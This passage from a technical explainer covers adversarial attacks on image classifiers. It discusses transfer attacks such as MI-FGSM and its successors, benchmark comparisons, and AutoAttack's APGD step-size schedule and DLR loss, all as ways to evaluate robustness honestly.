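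These rates also don't show how many images are vulnerable in total. Dong and colleagues' four surrogates attacked the same 1,000 images. If their successes overlapped as much as possible, the runs found adversarial examples for 15.7% of the images. If they succeeded on entirely different images, the total is 46.0%, well above the rate for the six-network attack. A tester measuring the target's robustness can count an image as vulnerable if any surrogate's version fools the target, although an attacker with a single try per image couldn't use all four versions.

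The success rate of a transfer attack also depends on the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues repeated the six-network attack with an L2 limit of $16\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of values in the image. This limit permits every change that the L∞ limit of 16 permits, plus many in which some values change by more than 16. The attack's success rate on the hardened Inception-ResNet v2 rose from 23.3% to 56.4%.

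Two years later, *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) reported an average success rate of 93.5% on the same three hardened networks, with the same L∞ budget of 16/255 and again without access to the targets. MI-FGSM from Inception v3 had averaged 12.7%. Treating that lower rate as a measure of robustness would have greatly overstated how robust the networks were.

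The surrogate's training can matter as much as its architecture. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran MI-FGSM on six copies of a 50-layer ResNet that differed only in the L∞ budget used for adversarial training, then tested the images on an ordinary Swin transformer. The transformer misclassified 41.2% of all the images made with an ordinarily trained copy, 88.4% with a copy trained at 0.5/255, and 44.4% with a copy trained at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is therefore 58.8% if the tester uses the first surrogate and 11.6% with the second. Jiang and Chen cite earlier work that explains the peak as a trade-off: adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but too much of it makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of other networks.

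Even the choice of software can change the result. With the same adversarially trained surrogate and Swin target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 68.6% of images in one code library and 42.2% in another. The libraries' defaults differ in the number of steps, the step size and the input preprocessing.

### What the successors of MI-FGSM change

MI-FGSM normalises a gradient, adds it to a running total and steps in the direction of the total's sign. Most of its successors keep the running total and the sign step but change how they compute the gradient.

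Lin and colleagues' NI-FGSM uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a form of momentum that looks ahead. The running total already largely determines where the image will go next, so the attack first moves the image in that direction and computes the gradient there, at

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha \mu g_t .$$

It then adds this gradient to the total and takes the sign step from $x_t$ as before. The look-ahead should let the attack correct its direction earlier.

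Taken literally, though, the look-ahead formula barely changes the image. Each normalised gradient has an L1 norm of 1, so after nine steps the accumulated gradient has an L1 norm of at most 9. An image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so with steps of 1.6 levels, the look-ahead changes the average value by less than a ten-thousandth of a level. If a program divides each gradient by its average absolute value instead of the sum, the look-ahead becomes comparable to a full step or more. That substitution doesn't affect MI-FGSM, because rescaling the accumulated gradient doesn't change its sign, so two programs can produce identical results for MI-FGSM but run very different versions of NI-FGSM.

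*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* introduced random resizing and padding, also called input diversity. At each step, with probability p, the attack resizes the image to a random size, pads it with zeros at random positions, and computes the gradient through this altered version. A perturbation that works at many sizes and positions should depend less on the details of one surrogate. At p = 1, the attack computes every gradient through an altered image, so it succeeds less often on the surrogate than the unmodified attack (p = 0) but tends to succeed more often on other networks.

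Translation smoothing looks for a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing gradients on many shifted copies would be slow, so the usual version approximates their average by blurring a single gradient with a small Gaussian kernel. Lin and colleagues used a 7 × 7 kernel.

Lin and colleagues also introduced scale copies, which are dimmer versions of the image. The attack replaces the gradient with an average over m copies,

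$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J(x_t / 2^i, y).$$

They found that four networks' losses stayed nearly constant when all pixel values were multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 1.3. The same network can therefore serve as an extra surrogate when given a dimmed image, without extra training. They use five copies of the image, so the attack needs five gradients per step. The dimmest copy has a sixteenth of the original brightness, slightly below the range where they found the losses stable.

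Variance tuning adds a correction to the gradient before normalising it. Wang and colleagues define the correction as the average gradient at random points x′ around the current image, minus the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\nabla J(x', y)] - \nabla J(x_t, y).$$

Their version of the attack uses $\nabla J(x_t, y) + V(x_t)$ in the update. The gradient at the image cancels, leaving only the average gradient over the neighbourhood, so this form of variance tuning is MI-FGSM with a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image.

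The adaptive matrix that Tao and colleagues proposed in December 2025 instead keeps the gradient and the running total and replaces the sign step. For each pixel value i, their attack, AdaMI, tracks a moving average of the squared total and divides by its square root:

$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1,i}^2, \qquad x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i} + \delta}} .$$

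Here β sets how much past values count in the average, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If both are zero, the fraction is the total divided by its absolute value. This equals the total's sign, so the attack is the same as MI-FGSM. Otherwise, a pixel takes a smaller step when its total has shrunk relative to its past values. In the earlier two-pixel example, the total went from (0.75, −0.25) to (0.5, −1.0). With β = 0.5 and a negligible δ, both pixels first move by 1.41α. On the second step, pixel one moves by 0.97α and pixel two by 1.39α, where MI-FGSM would move both equally. These steps can leave the allowed region, so AdaMI projects the image back after each one.

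Yin and colleagues had tried something similar in 2020 with Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks, using steps that shrink over time. Transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, their attack succeeded on 60.7% of images, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM. On the hardened Inception-ResNet v2, the rates were only 8.5% and 6.5%, a much smaller gain than changing the surrogate gave.

### Rankings under equal settings

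Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes all the gradient and input changes above except AdaMI, with the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The gains are uneven across four of its targets: two ordinary networks (VGG-16 and Swin), an adversarially trained model, and DiffPure, a defence that uses a generative model to clean the image before classifying it.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
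|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Nesterov look-ahead | 66.5% | 29.7% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| Random resizing and padding | 71.0% | 45.3% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| Translation smoothing | 57.9% | 19.0% | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| Scale copies | 70.2% | 43.5% | 40.8% | 17.7% |
| Variance tuning | 70.8% | 53.5% | 41.9% | 22.9% |

Translation smoothing does not help the attack on VGG-16 and makes it considerably less effective on Swin, but on DiffPure it has the highest success rate of the six attacks. A tester who chose among the six by their results on ordinary networks would have rejected it.

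The success rate against the adversarially trained model stays at about 40% across the attacks, and even plain I-FGSM reaches 39.7%. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including images that the target gets wrong without any attack. Most of the 40% is therefore probably ordinary classification error, and the attacks may have caused very few of the mistakes.

Changing the surrogate does change the result. DRA fine-tunes a ResNet-50 so that its gradients lead away from the natural distribution of images in the correct class, then runs MI-FGSM on it. It scored 70.8% on the same target. If the target's clean error rate is around 38%, MI-FGSM on the original ResNet-50 made the target misclassify about 4% of the images it had classified correctly, and DRA made it misclassify about half.

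Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, compared more than 30 methods. Each of ten ImageNet networks served as the surrogate in turn, with the other nine as targets. The main tests used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255, and measured the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Plain I-FGSM left average accuracy at 91.58%, while the best combination of optimiser and input changes reduced it to 42.42%. That combination added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a variant of momentum called PI-FGSM. Replacing PI-FGSM with Nesterov momentum (42.45%) or MI-FGSM's original momentum (42.46%) made no practical difference.

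A method that greatly improves a basic attack may not help when added to a combination of other methods. When Li and colleagues added NAA, an attack on a network's internal features, to I-FGSM, average accuracy fell from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they added it to the best combination, accuracy was 42.60%, slightly higher than with the combination alone. Adding scale copies also weakened the combination slightly, with accuracy at 43.12%, although they used only one random copy per step to save computation.

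Comparisons can also be unfair when attacks use different amounts of computation. Variance tuning computes about 20 extra gradients at every step. When Li and colleagues gave a simple baseline the same random noise and the same number of gradients, it outperformed variance tuning. This fits the cancellation in the formula above, since the improvement seems to come from the neighbourhood average. Wang and colleagues note that several later gradient attacks fail to beat variance tuning, but some of those attacks use far fewer gradients.

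The best surrogate also changed with the attack. ResNet-50 was best for plain I-FGSM and reduced average accuracy to 87.79%. The ViT-B transformer was best for the best combination and reduced it to 32.74%. Inception v3, which Dong and colleagues used for most of their detailed tests, was the worst of the ten surrogates for that combination and reduced average accuracy only to 58.62%.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested transfer across a wider range of architectures than earlier studies, which had mostly used convolutional networks. Those networks share some biases in how they process images. With the wider range, the ranking of the attacks changed, and no single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

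### When random resizing weakens the attack

Many transfer attacks now use random resizing by default. Jiang and Chen found that this can backfire when the surrogate has had adversarial training. With the six ResNet-50 surrogates and the Swin target described above, the success rates were:

| Surrogate's training budget | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with resizing |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
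| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

In a separate test with another adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and four ordinary targets, resizing cut the average success rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. The drop ranged from 5.1 percentage points on Inception v3 to 16.2 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. With an ordinary surrogate, resizing raised the average from 44.0% to 58.6%.

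All of these targets had ordinary training, so the harm does not come from a robust target. In a CIFAR-10 test that included an adversarially trained target, resizing lowered a robust surrogate's score by 6.8 points against VGG-16 but barely changed it against the robust target.

Jiang and Chen suggest, as a candidate explanation, that averaging over resized images reduces noise in the gradient but also distorts it. They measured the noise by comparing the gradient at an image with gradients at random points within 1/255 of it. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for adversarially trained versions. At a similarity of 0.98, a surrogate's gradient has little noise to remove, so averaging mostly distorts it. The explanation has gaps, since the pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 and its direction didn't hold on CIFAR-100.

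They also turned the measurement into a rule that switches resizing off when the similarity exceeds 0.92. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for seven new ImageNet surrogates, but for only three of seven CIFAR-100 surrogates. They found it no better than checking whether the surrogate had been adversarially trained.

Li and colleagues' earlier results show a similar pattern. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, moving from I-FGSM to their best combination cut average target accuracy from 87.79% to 35.70%. With an adversarially trained surrogate, accuracy fell only from 47.49% to 43.00%, and with DRA's fine-tuned surrogate it rose from 48.55% to 51.10%. The combination changes several things at once, so we can't tell from these numbers whether resizing was responsible.

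Robust surrogates are still worth using. In Jiang and Chen's four-target test, the robust surrogate beat the ordinary one 65.7% to 58.6% when both used resizing. But a tester who leaves resizing on by default will make the target look more robust than it is. Running the attack with and without resizing takes little extra compute.

### MI-FGSM as a white-box test

A tester who has the target's weights could skip the surrogate and run MI-FGSM directly on the target, but this is a weak test. MI-FGSM's near-perfect success rate on undefended networks is not a reason to choose it, because other iterative attacks match it. In Yin and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, PGD had a white-box success rate of 99.8% and MI-FGSM 100%, even though the transfer rate to Inception v4 was 18.9% for PGD and 54.3% for MI-FGSM.

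The standard step size, α = ε/T, weakens the attack on a network with real robustness because it leaves no room to make up for an early mistake. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel value that moves down for three steps and then up for seven finishes only 0.4ε above where it started. Momentum can make this worse by delaying the change of direction. Adding steps doesn't help if the tester keeps α = ε/T, because each step shrinks in proportion.

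The attack also always starts from the unchanged image and uses only one loss, cross-entropy. If a defence flattens that loss around the image, the attack will fail in the same way each time it is run. For a confidently classified image, the gradient can round to zero, and then the normalisation divides zero by zero. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size and can use a different loss, is better suited to white-box testing.

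### When transfer is the right threat model

A transfer test is suited to cases where the attacker can't inspect the target model or learn from its answers. For example, an attacker might have one chance to get an image past a private content filter that bans the account after a failed attempt. The success rate of the attacker's best single method is then close to the number the defender needs.

Li and colleagues note that in nearly all published transfer tests, the attacker has either the target's training data or a surrogate trained on the same dataset. This is realistic for ImageNet networks, since anyone can download both, but such a test may overstate the danger to a system trained on private medical scans.

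More often, the transfer setting makes a defense look stronger than it is, because a transfer rate from one fixed surrogate does not account for other attacks that may be available. If the weights are public, or an employee could leak them, the attacker can run a white-box attack. If the target is a lightly modified version of a public network, that network is a nearly perfect surrogate. The winners of the targeted track in the NIPS 2017 competition relied on defenders building their models this way. An attacker who can send queries can train an imitation of the target, as Papernot and colleagues did with Amazon's classifier, or try images from several surrogates until one works.

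The defender also usually chooses the surrogate, and a weak choice makes the target look more robust than it is, even if the defender is honest. A more demanding test would include a surrogate with the target's architecture, another trained with the same defence, and a third with light adversarial training. It would report the attack success rate for each surrogate, along with the share of images for which at least one surrogate produced a successful attack.

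## AutoAttack's gradient attacks: automatic step size and a rescaling-proof loss

AutoAttack includes two white-box attacks that follow the target's gradients. Both run Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which automates the choices testers used to make by hand. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that Croce and Hein designed because cross-entropy can fail completely on a confident network.

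### Four faults in PGD

PGD keeps the same step size throughout a run, and its results depend heavily on it. Croce and Hein's earlier paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), tested six sizes between ε and ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Steps of ε/10 worked best on average under an L∞ limit, and ε/4 was best or close to best under an L2 limit. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) recommended starting with steps of 0.1, cutting them tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters, and then tuning this schedule. A defender who tunes the step size carelessly will report too high a robust accuracy.

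PGD also uses the same step size whether it has a budget of 20 iterations or 1,000. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps don't give better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) shows the same early rise and plateau in 20-step runs.

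The third fault is that PGD never checks whether the loss is going up, so it can jump back and forth across a peak until the run ends. The fourth is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero.

### The APGD update

At each iteration APGD takes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in some of the image's previous movement. With J as the chosen loss and η as the current step size, the L∞ version is

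$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big),$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha (z_{k+1} - x_k) + (1-\alpha)(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

Croce and Hein set α to 0.75, so each new movement is three quarters of the current gradient step plus one quarter of the previous movement. The first iteration has no previous movement, so it takes the plain gradient step. For an L2 limit, the attack uses the gradient divided by its L2 norm instead of the gradient's sign.

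The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range for each pixel value. A step that large always overshoots or just reaches the edge, so the projection puts every pixel value with a non-zero gradient at one end of its range. Suppose ε is 8 levels and a pixel value starts 2 levels above the original. A positive gradient takes it to +8. If the gradient then turns negative, the plain step would take it to −8, and the update gives

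$$8 + 0.75 \times (-16) + 0.25 \times (8 - 2) = -2.5.$$

If the gradient stays negative, the next update gives −9.25, which the projection clips to −8. Momentum delays the full reversal by one iteration. Croce and Hein wanted to restrain the updates in this way because the early steps are so large.

APGD's momentum rule differs from MI-FGSM's. MI-FGSM adds up normalised gradients and takes the sign of the total, while APGD takes the sign of the newest gradient alone and adds part of the image's previous change. Past steps also lose influence much faster in APGD. Ignoring the projection, a step from three iterations ago has a weight of $0.75 \times 0.25^3$, or about 1%, in the current movement, whereas MI-FGSM with μ = 1 keeps old gradients at full weight. Raising α reduces momentum in APGD and α = 1 switches it off, whereas raising μ increases momentum in MI-FGSM and μ = 0 switches it off.

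### When the step size halves

APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. The first interval takes up a fraction $d_1 = 0.22$ of the budget of N iterations. The later intervals, and the iteration $w_j$ at which checkpoint j falls, follow from

$$d_{j+1} = \max(d_j - 0.03,\; 0.06), \qquad w_j = \lceil N\,(d_1 + \dots + d_j) \rceil .$$

Each interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the second checkpoint comes 22 − 3 = 19 iterations after the first, and the third comes 16 iterations after the second.

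At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than a fraction ρ = 0.75 of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

For 100 iterations, the schedule and the requirement in condition 1 are as follows:

| Checkpoint (iteration) | Steps since the last one | Steps that must raise the loss |
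|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 |

Condition 2 detects runs that cycle without improving on their best loss. If the loss repeatedly climbs for three steps and falls all the way back on the fourth, three quarters of the steps raise the loss, which can be enough to meet condition 1's requirement. The exemption after a halving gives the smaller step size a full interval to exceed the previous best loss.

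Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also moves the image back to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to start from the best point found rather than the last one reached.

If APGD halves the step at all eight checkpoints, the step shrinks from 2ε to ε/128. When ε is 8 levels, that is a drop from 16 levels to 1/16 of a level. The large early steps explore distant parts of the allowed region, much as random restarts do, and the small late steps move toward the nearest local maximum of the loss.

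APGD's step-size schedule scales with the iteration budget. A run of 1,000 iterations keeps its 2ε steps for at least 220 iterations, so stopping it after 100 is not the same as running APGD with a budget of 100. In Croce and Hein's tests on four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss rose more slowly with larger budgets but ended higher. PGD with momentum levelled off at a lower loss for all seven step sizes they tried, even with 1,000 iterations.

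APGD loses most of this design when it runs for very few steps. Torchattacks, a library of attack code, runs it for 10 steps by default. The first checkpoint then comes after two steps and later ones after every step, so one step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve the step size. A tester who wants the attack that Croce and Hein evaluated has to set the number of steps to 100.

In the code, each image in a batch has its own step size, so a difficult image doesn't slow down the others. The program also saves any misclassified image it finds, even if another image in the run has a higher loss.

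Other attacks have since used the same step-size rule. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) changed the direction of each step but kept the initial step size of 2ε, the checkpoints and both conditions. APGD is also still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate a new kind of defence.

### Why cross-entropy fails on confident models

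Changing the step size doesn't help if the gradient is zero. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) using PGD with and without momentum, at three step sizes each, and then APGD, all on the cross-entropy loss. All seven attacks gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD on a different loss reduced robust accuracy to about 40%.

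The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image explains this:

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

The first term lowers the correct class's logit, and the others raise the logits of the wrong classes. When the network gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are tiny. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect an L∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's signs. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough number is rounded to zero and its sign is lost.

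In the usual 32-bit format, the gradient vanishes in two stages. The largest representable number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so once the correct class leads by about 17 logits, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the first term disappears. The remaining gradient points the attack in the wrong direction because it accounts only for raising the other logits, not for lowering the correct one. Once the lead reaches somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles the smallest numbers, the other probabilities also round to zero and so does the whole gradient. In 16-bit arithmetic, this second stage can begin at a lead of about 17.

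A network can reach such leads without being any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 100 makes every lead 100 times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged, on clean and adversarial images alike. Croce and Hein tested the reverse by dividing the logits of the network from Atzmon and colleagues by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. For each divisor, they ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy. Since division can't change which images fool the network, the higher accuracy measured with the original logits was a numerical artifact.

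This form of gradient masking can occur in models with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. For one filled-in bubble, a 20-layer ResNet produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient was exactly zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a non-zero gradient. In one version of that ResNet, all 1,000 clean bubbles they tested had a zero gradient at PGD's first step.

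APGD on cross-entropy gave absurd results there. That ResNet's measured robust accuracy stayed at 100% even with an L∞ budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker turn a blank bubble into a filled one. For a second version, trained on harder marks as well, measured robust accuracy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss built directly on the logits, measured robust accuracy fell to 0% at 255/255 for the first network and to 0% at 4/255 for the second.

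A random start doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the gradient can be zero at the new point too. APGD's checkpoints don't help either. When the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change and the loss never rises, so APGD keeps halving the step size, which still doesn't move the image.

### The difference of logits ratio

The obvious repair is to leave out the softmax. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in 2017, compares the correct class's logit with the highest of the others:

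$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i .$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so its sign, unlike that of cross-entropy, shows whether the attack has succeeded. Its gradient has no factor that shrinks as the network grows more confident. But the loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

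They wanted a loss that depends on no more than the decision does. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged, and so does multiplying every logit by the same positive number. The CW loss already ignores the addition, because it is a difference. Dividing it by another difference of logits cancels the multiplication. The result is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss,

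$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x, y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on.

The denominator skips the second-largest logit because using it would make the gradient zero on correctly classified images. For these images, the numerator is minus the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, so dividing by that same gap would give a constant −1. With the third-largest logit in the denominator, the loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and reaches 0 when the top two classes tie.

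Suppose a network gives four classes logits of 10, 8, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. The DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3) = −2/7. Multiplying all the logits by 100 has these effects in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Loss | Logits (10, 8, 3, 1) | Logits (1000, 800, 300, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.128 | 0, with a zero gradient |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −2/7 | −2/7 |

With the original logits, the second class has a probability of 0.119, and the cross-entropy gradient is usable. After the multiplication, the second class's probability should be about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest number the format can represent.

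The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Differentiating the DLR loss at the original logits gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{-5\,\nabla_x z_1 + 7\,\nabla_x z_2 - 2\,\nabla_x z_3}{49}.$$

The CW gradient is $\nabla_x z_2 - \nabla_x z_1$. DLR also lowers the correct class's logit and raises the runner-up's, but it puts more weight on the runner-up and lowers the third class's logit as well. It favours images where two classes are nearly tied and well ahead of the rest, which Croce and Hein describe as a bias towards changing the decision.

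If the correct class has the third-largest logit, the DLR loss's numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient vanishes. The image is already adversarial by then, so measured robust accuracy is unaffected, but an attacker who wants a more confident mistake may be unable to make further progress. The denominator is zero when the top three logits are equal, so Torchattacks adds $10^{-12}$ to it.

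The DLR loss requires a third logit, which a two-class classifier doesn't have. Mahmood and colleagues had this problem with their ballot classifiers, so they kept only the loss's numerator, which is the CW loss. That was enough to avoid the zero gradients, so on these networks the main benefit came from dropping the softmax rather than from the ratio.

### Aiming at one class at a time

The untargeted DLR loss chases whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and that may not be the easiest one to reach. The targeted version picks a wrong class t and stays with it:

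$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})} .$$

The old denominator would fail here whenever t was in third place, because it would again equal the numerator apart from the sign. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this. In the example, the denominator is 10 − (3 + 1)/2 = 8, and the loss is −2/8 when the target is the second class, −7/8 when it is the third and −9/8 when it is the fourth. All three values change as the logits change. The formula needs at least four classes.

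Croce and Hein run this attack nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. The attack succeeds if any run produces a misclassification. They compared it with five random restarts of the untargeted DLR attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack found a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 networks. The gap was usually one to three percentage points, but for one CIFAR-10 network the targeted attack found a robust accuracy of 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted attack. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger for six of nine networks.

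Nine runs take a lot of computation. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured how much on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For a wide ResNet with an L∞ budget of 8/255, APGD on cross-entropy left 28.6% of all images misclassified and used 196 passes through the network per image. Adding the targeted attack raised the share to 32.2% and the number of passes to 1,440.

A cheaper method gets most of the way there. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop and untargeted DLR for everything after that. This small change beat plain DLR on all twelve networks they tested. A further refinement begins by pushing the image away from an unlikely class for a few steps. On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, the results were:

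| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| The same with the refinement | 67.44% | 275 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The reverse order, DLR first and then cross-entropy, worked much less well. This suggests that cross-entropy is better for choosing the initial direction and DLR is better for the later steps, although Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't explain why a single gradient matters so much.

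### How much the step size and the loss each contribute

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 networks that their makers had trained or designed to resist L∞ attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The momentum rule was APGD's own, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 was the version that most often found the lowest robust accuracy, and its averages appear in the last column:

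| Loss | Networks where APGD beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Average, best PGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

APGD consistently beats PGD, but usually by a small margin. The average improvement over the best PGD version is between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points, and a tester who happened to choose ε/4 would have lost little on a typical network. The first results column is a harder test for APGD because it compares APGD with whichever of the six versions did best on each network, which a tester can't know without running them all.

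Changing the loss has a larger effect. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowers average robust accuracy across the 43 networks by 5.5 points. About 3.3 of those points come from three networks on which cross-entropy fails badly, and on most of the others the choice of loss matters little. In the worst case, a CIFAR-10 network kept 85.58% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but less than 1% with DLR.

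Cross-entropy is the stronger loss on some ordinary adversarially trained networks, so running both losses is safer than guessing which is stronger. APGD lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues to 44.56% with cross-entropy and to about 46% with DLR. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD with several losses on 30 networks and found DLR weaker than cross-entropy on 12 of them. But DLR was stronger on all eight recent networks where Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared the two, by 0.4 to 4.9 points.

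DLR's advantage over CW is less clear-cut. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because CW was up to 21 points worse on individual networks and never more than 5 points better. But CW did better on the network from Atzmon and colleagues, which Croce and Hein use as an example of vanishing gradients. APGD left that network with about 40% robust accuracy using CW and 44.5% using untargeted DLR. For networks trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

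APGD is weaker than PGD mainly on networks where the largest step, 2ε, works best. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with feature scattering, PGD on cross-entropy left 67.38% robust accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 57.31% with steps of 2ε, while APGD left 62.03%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that following its slope helps little. In that case, PGD with very large steps works as a partly informed random search, and APGD loses that advantage when it halves its steps. A large gain from very large steps is therefore a warning sign of gradient masking. DLR helps on this network, but neither loss can fix a gradient that is uninformative for reasons other than scale, such as when the network's output jumps abruptly as the image changes.

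### Rescaling cross-entropy instead

Cross-entropy can also be made immune to rescaling while keeping the softmax. Yu and colleagues build on an earlier loss, MIFPE, which divides all the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy. The gradient calculation treats that gap as a constant. Logits of (10, 8, 3, 1) become (5, 4, 1.5, 0.5), and so do logits a hundred times larger. The correct class then has a probability of 0.71, and no part of the gradient is at risk of rounding to zero. Unlike DLR, the loss takes every class into account.

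Their own version, T-MIFPE, recalculates the scaling factor at each iteration to keep the worst-case rounding error as small as possible. On the network from Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD left these robust accuracies:

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR, untargeted | 45.10% |
| MIFPE | 40.15% |
| T-MIFPE | 40.12% |
| CW | 40.07% |

T-MIFPE found a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR on all 30 networks. Its extra theory seems to add little, since its results are usually within a tenth of a point of the simpler MIFPE's. On 14 of the 15 networks for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, which takes much more computation. On the fifteenth, the gap was 7.3 points, which is a good reason not to rely on any single loss.

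In these runs, the step size started near 2ε and shrank to almost nothing along a fixed cosine curve, regardless of the loss, instead of being adjusted at checkpoints as in APGD. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the two schedules using the same loss, so the results don't show which is better. They suggest that much of the benefit may come from starting with very large steps and ending with very small ones, and less from deciding at each checkpoint whether to shrink them.

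## How AutoAttack combines four attacks into one number

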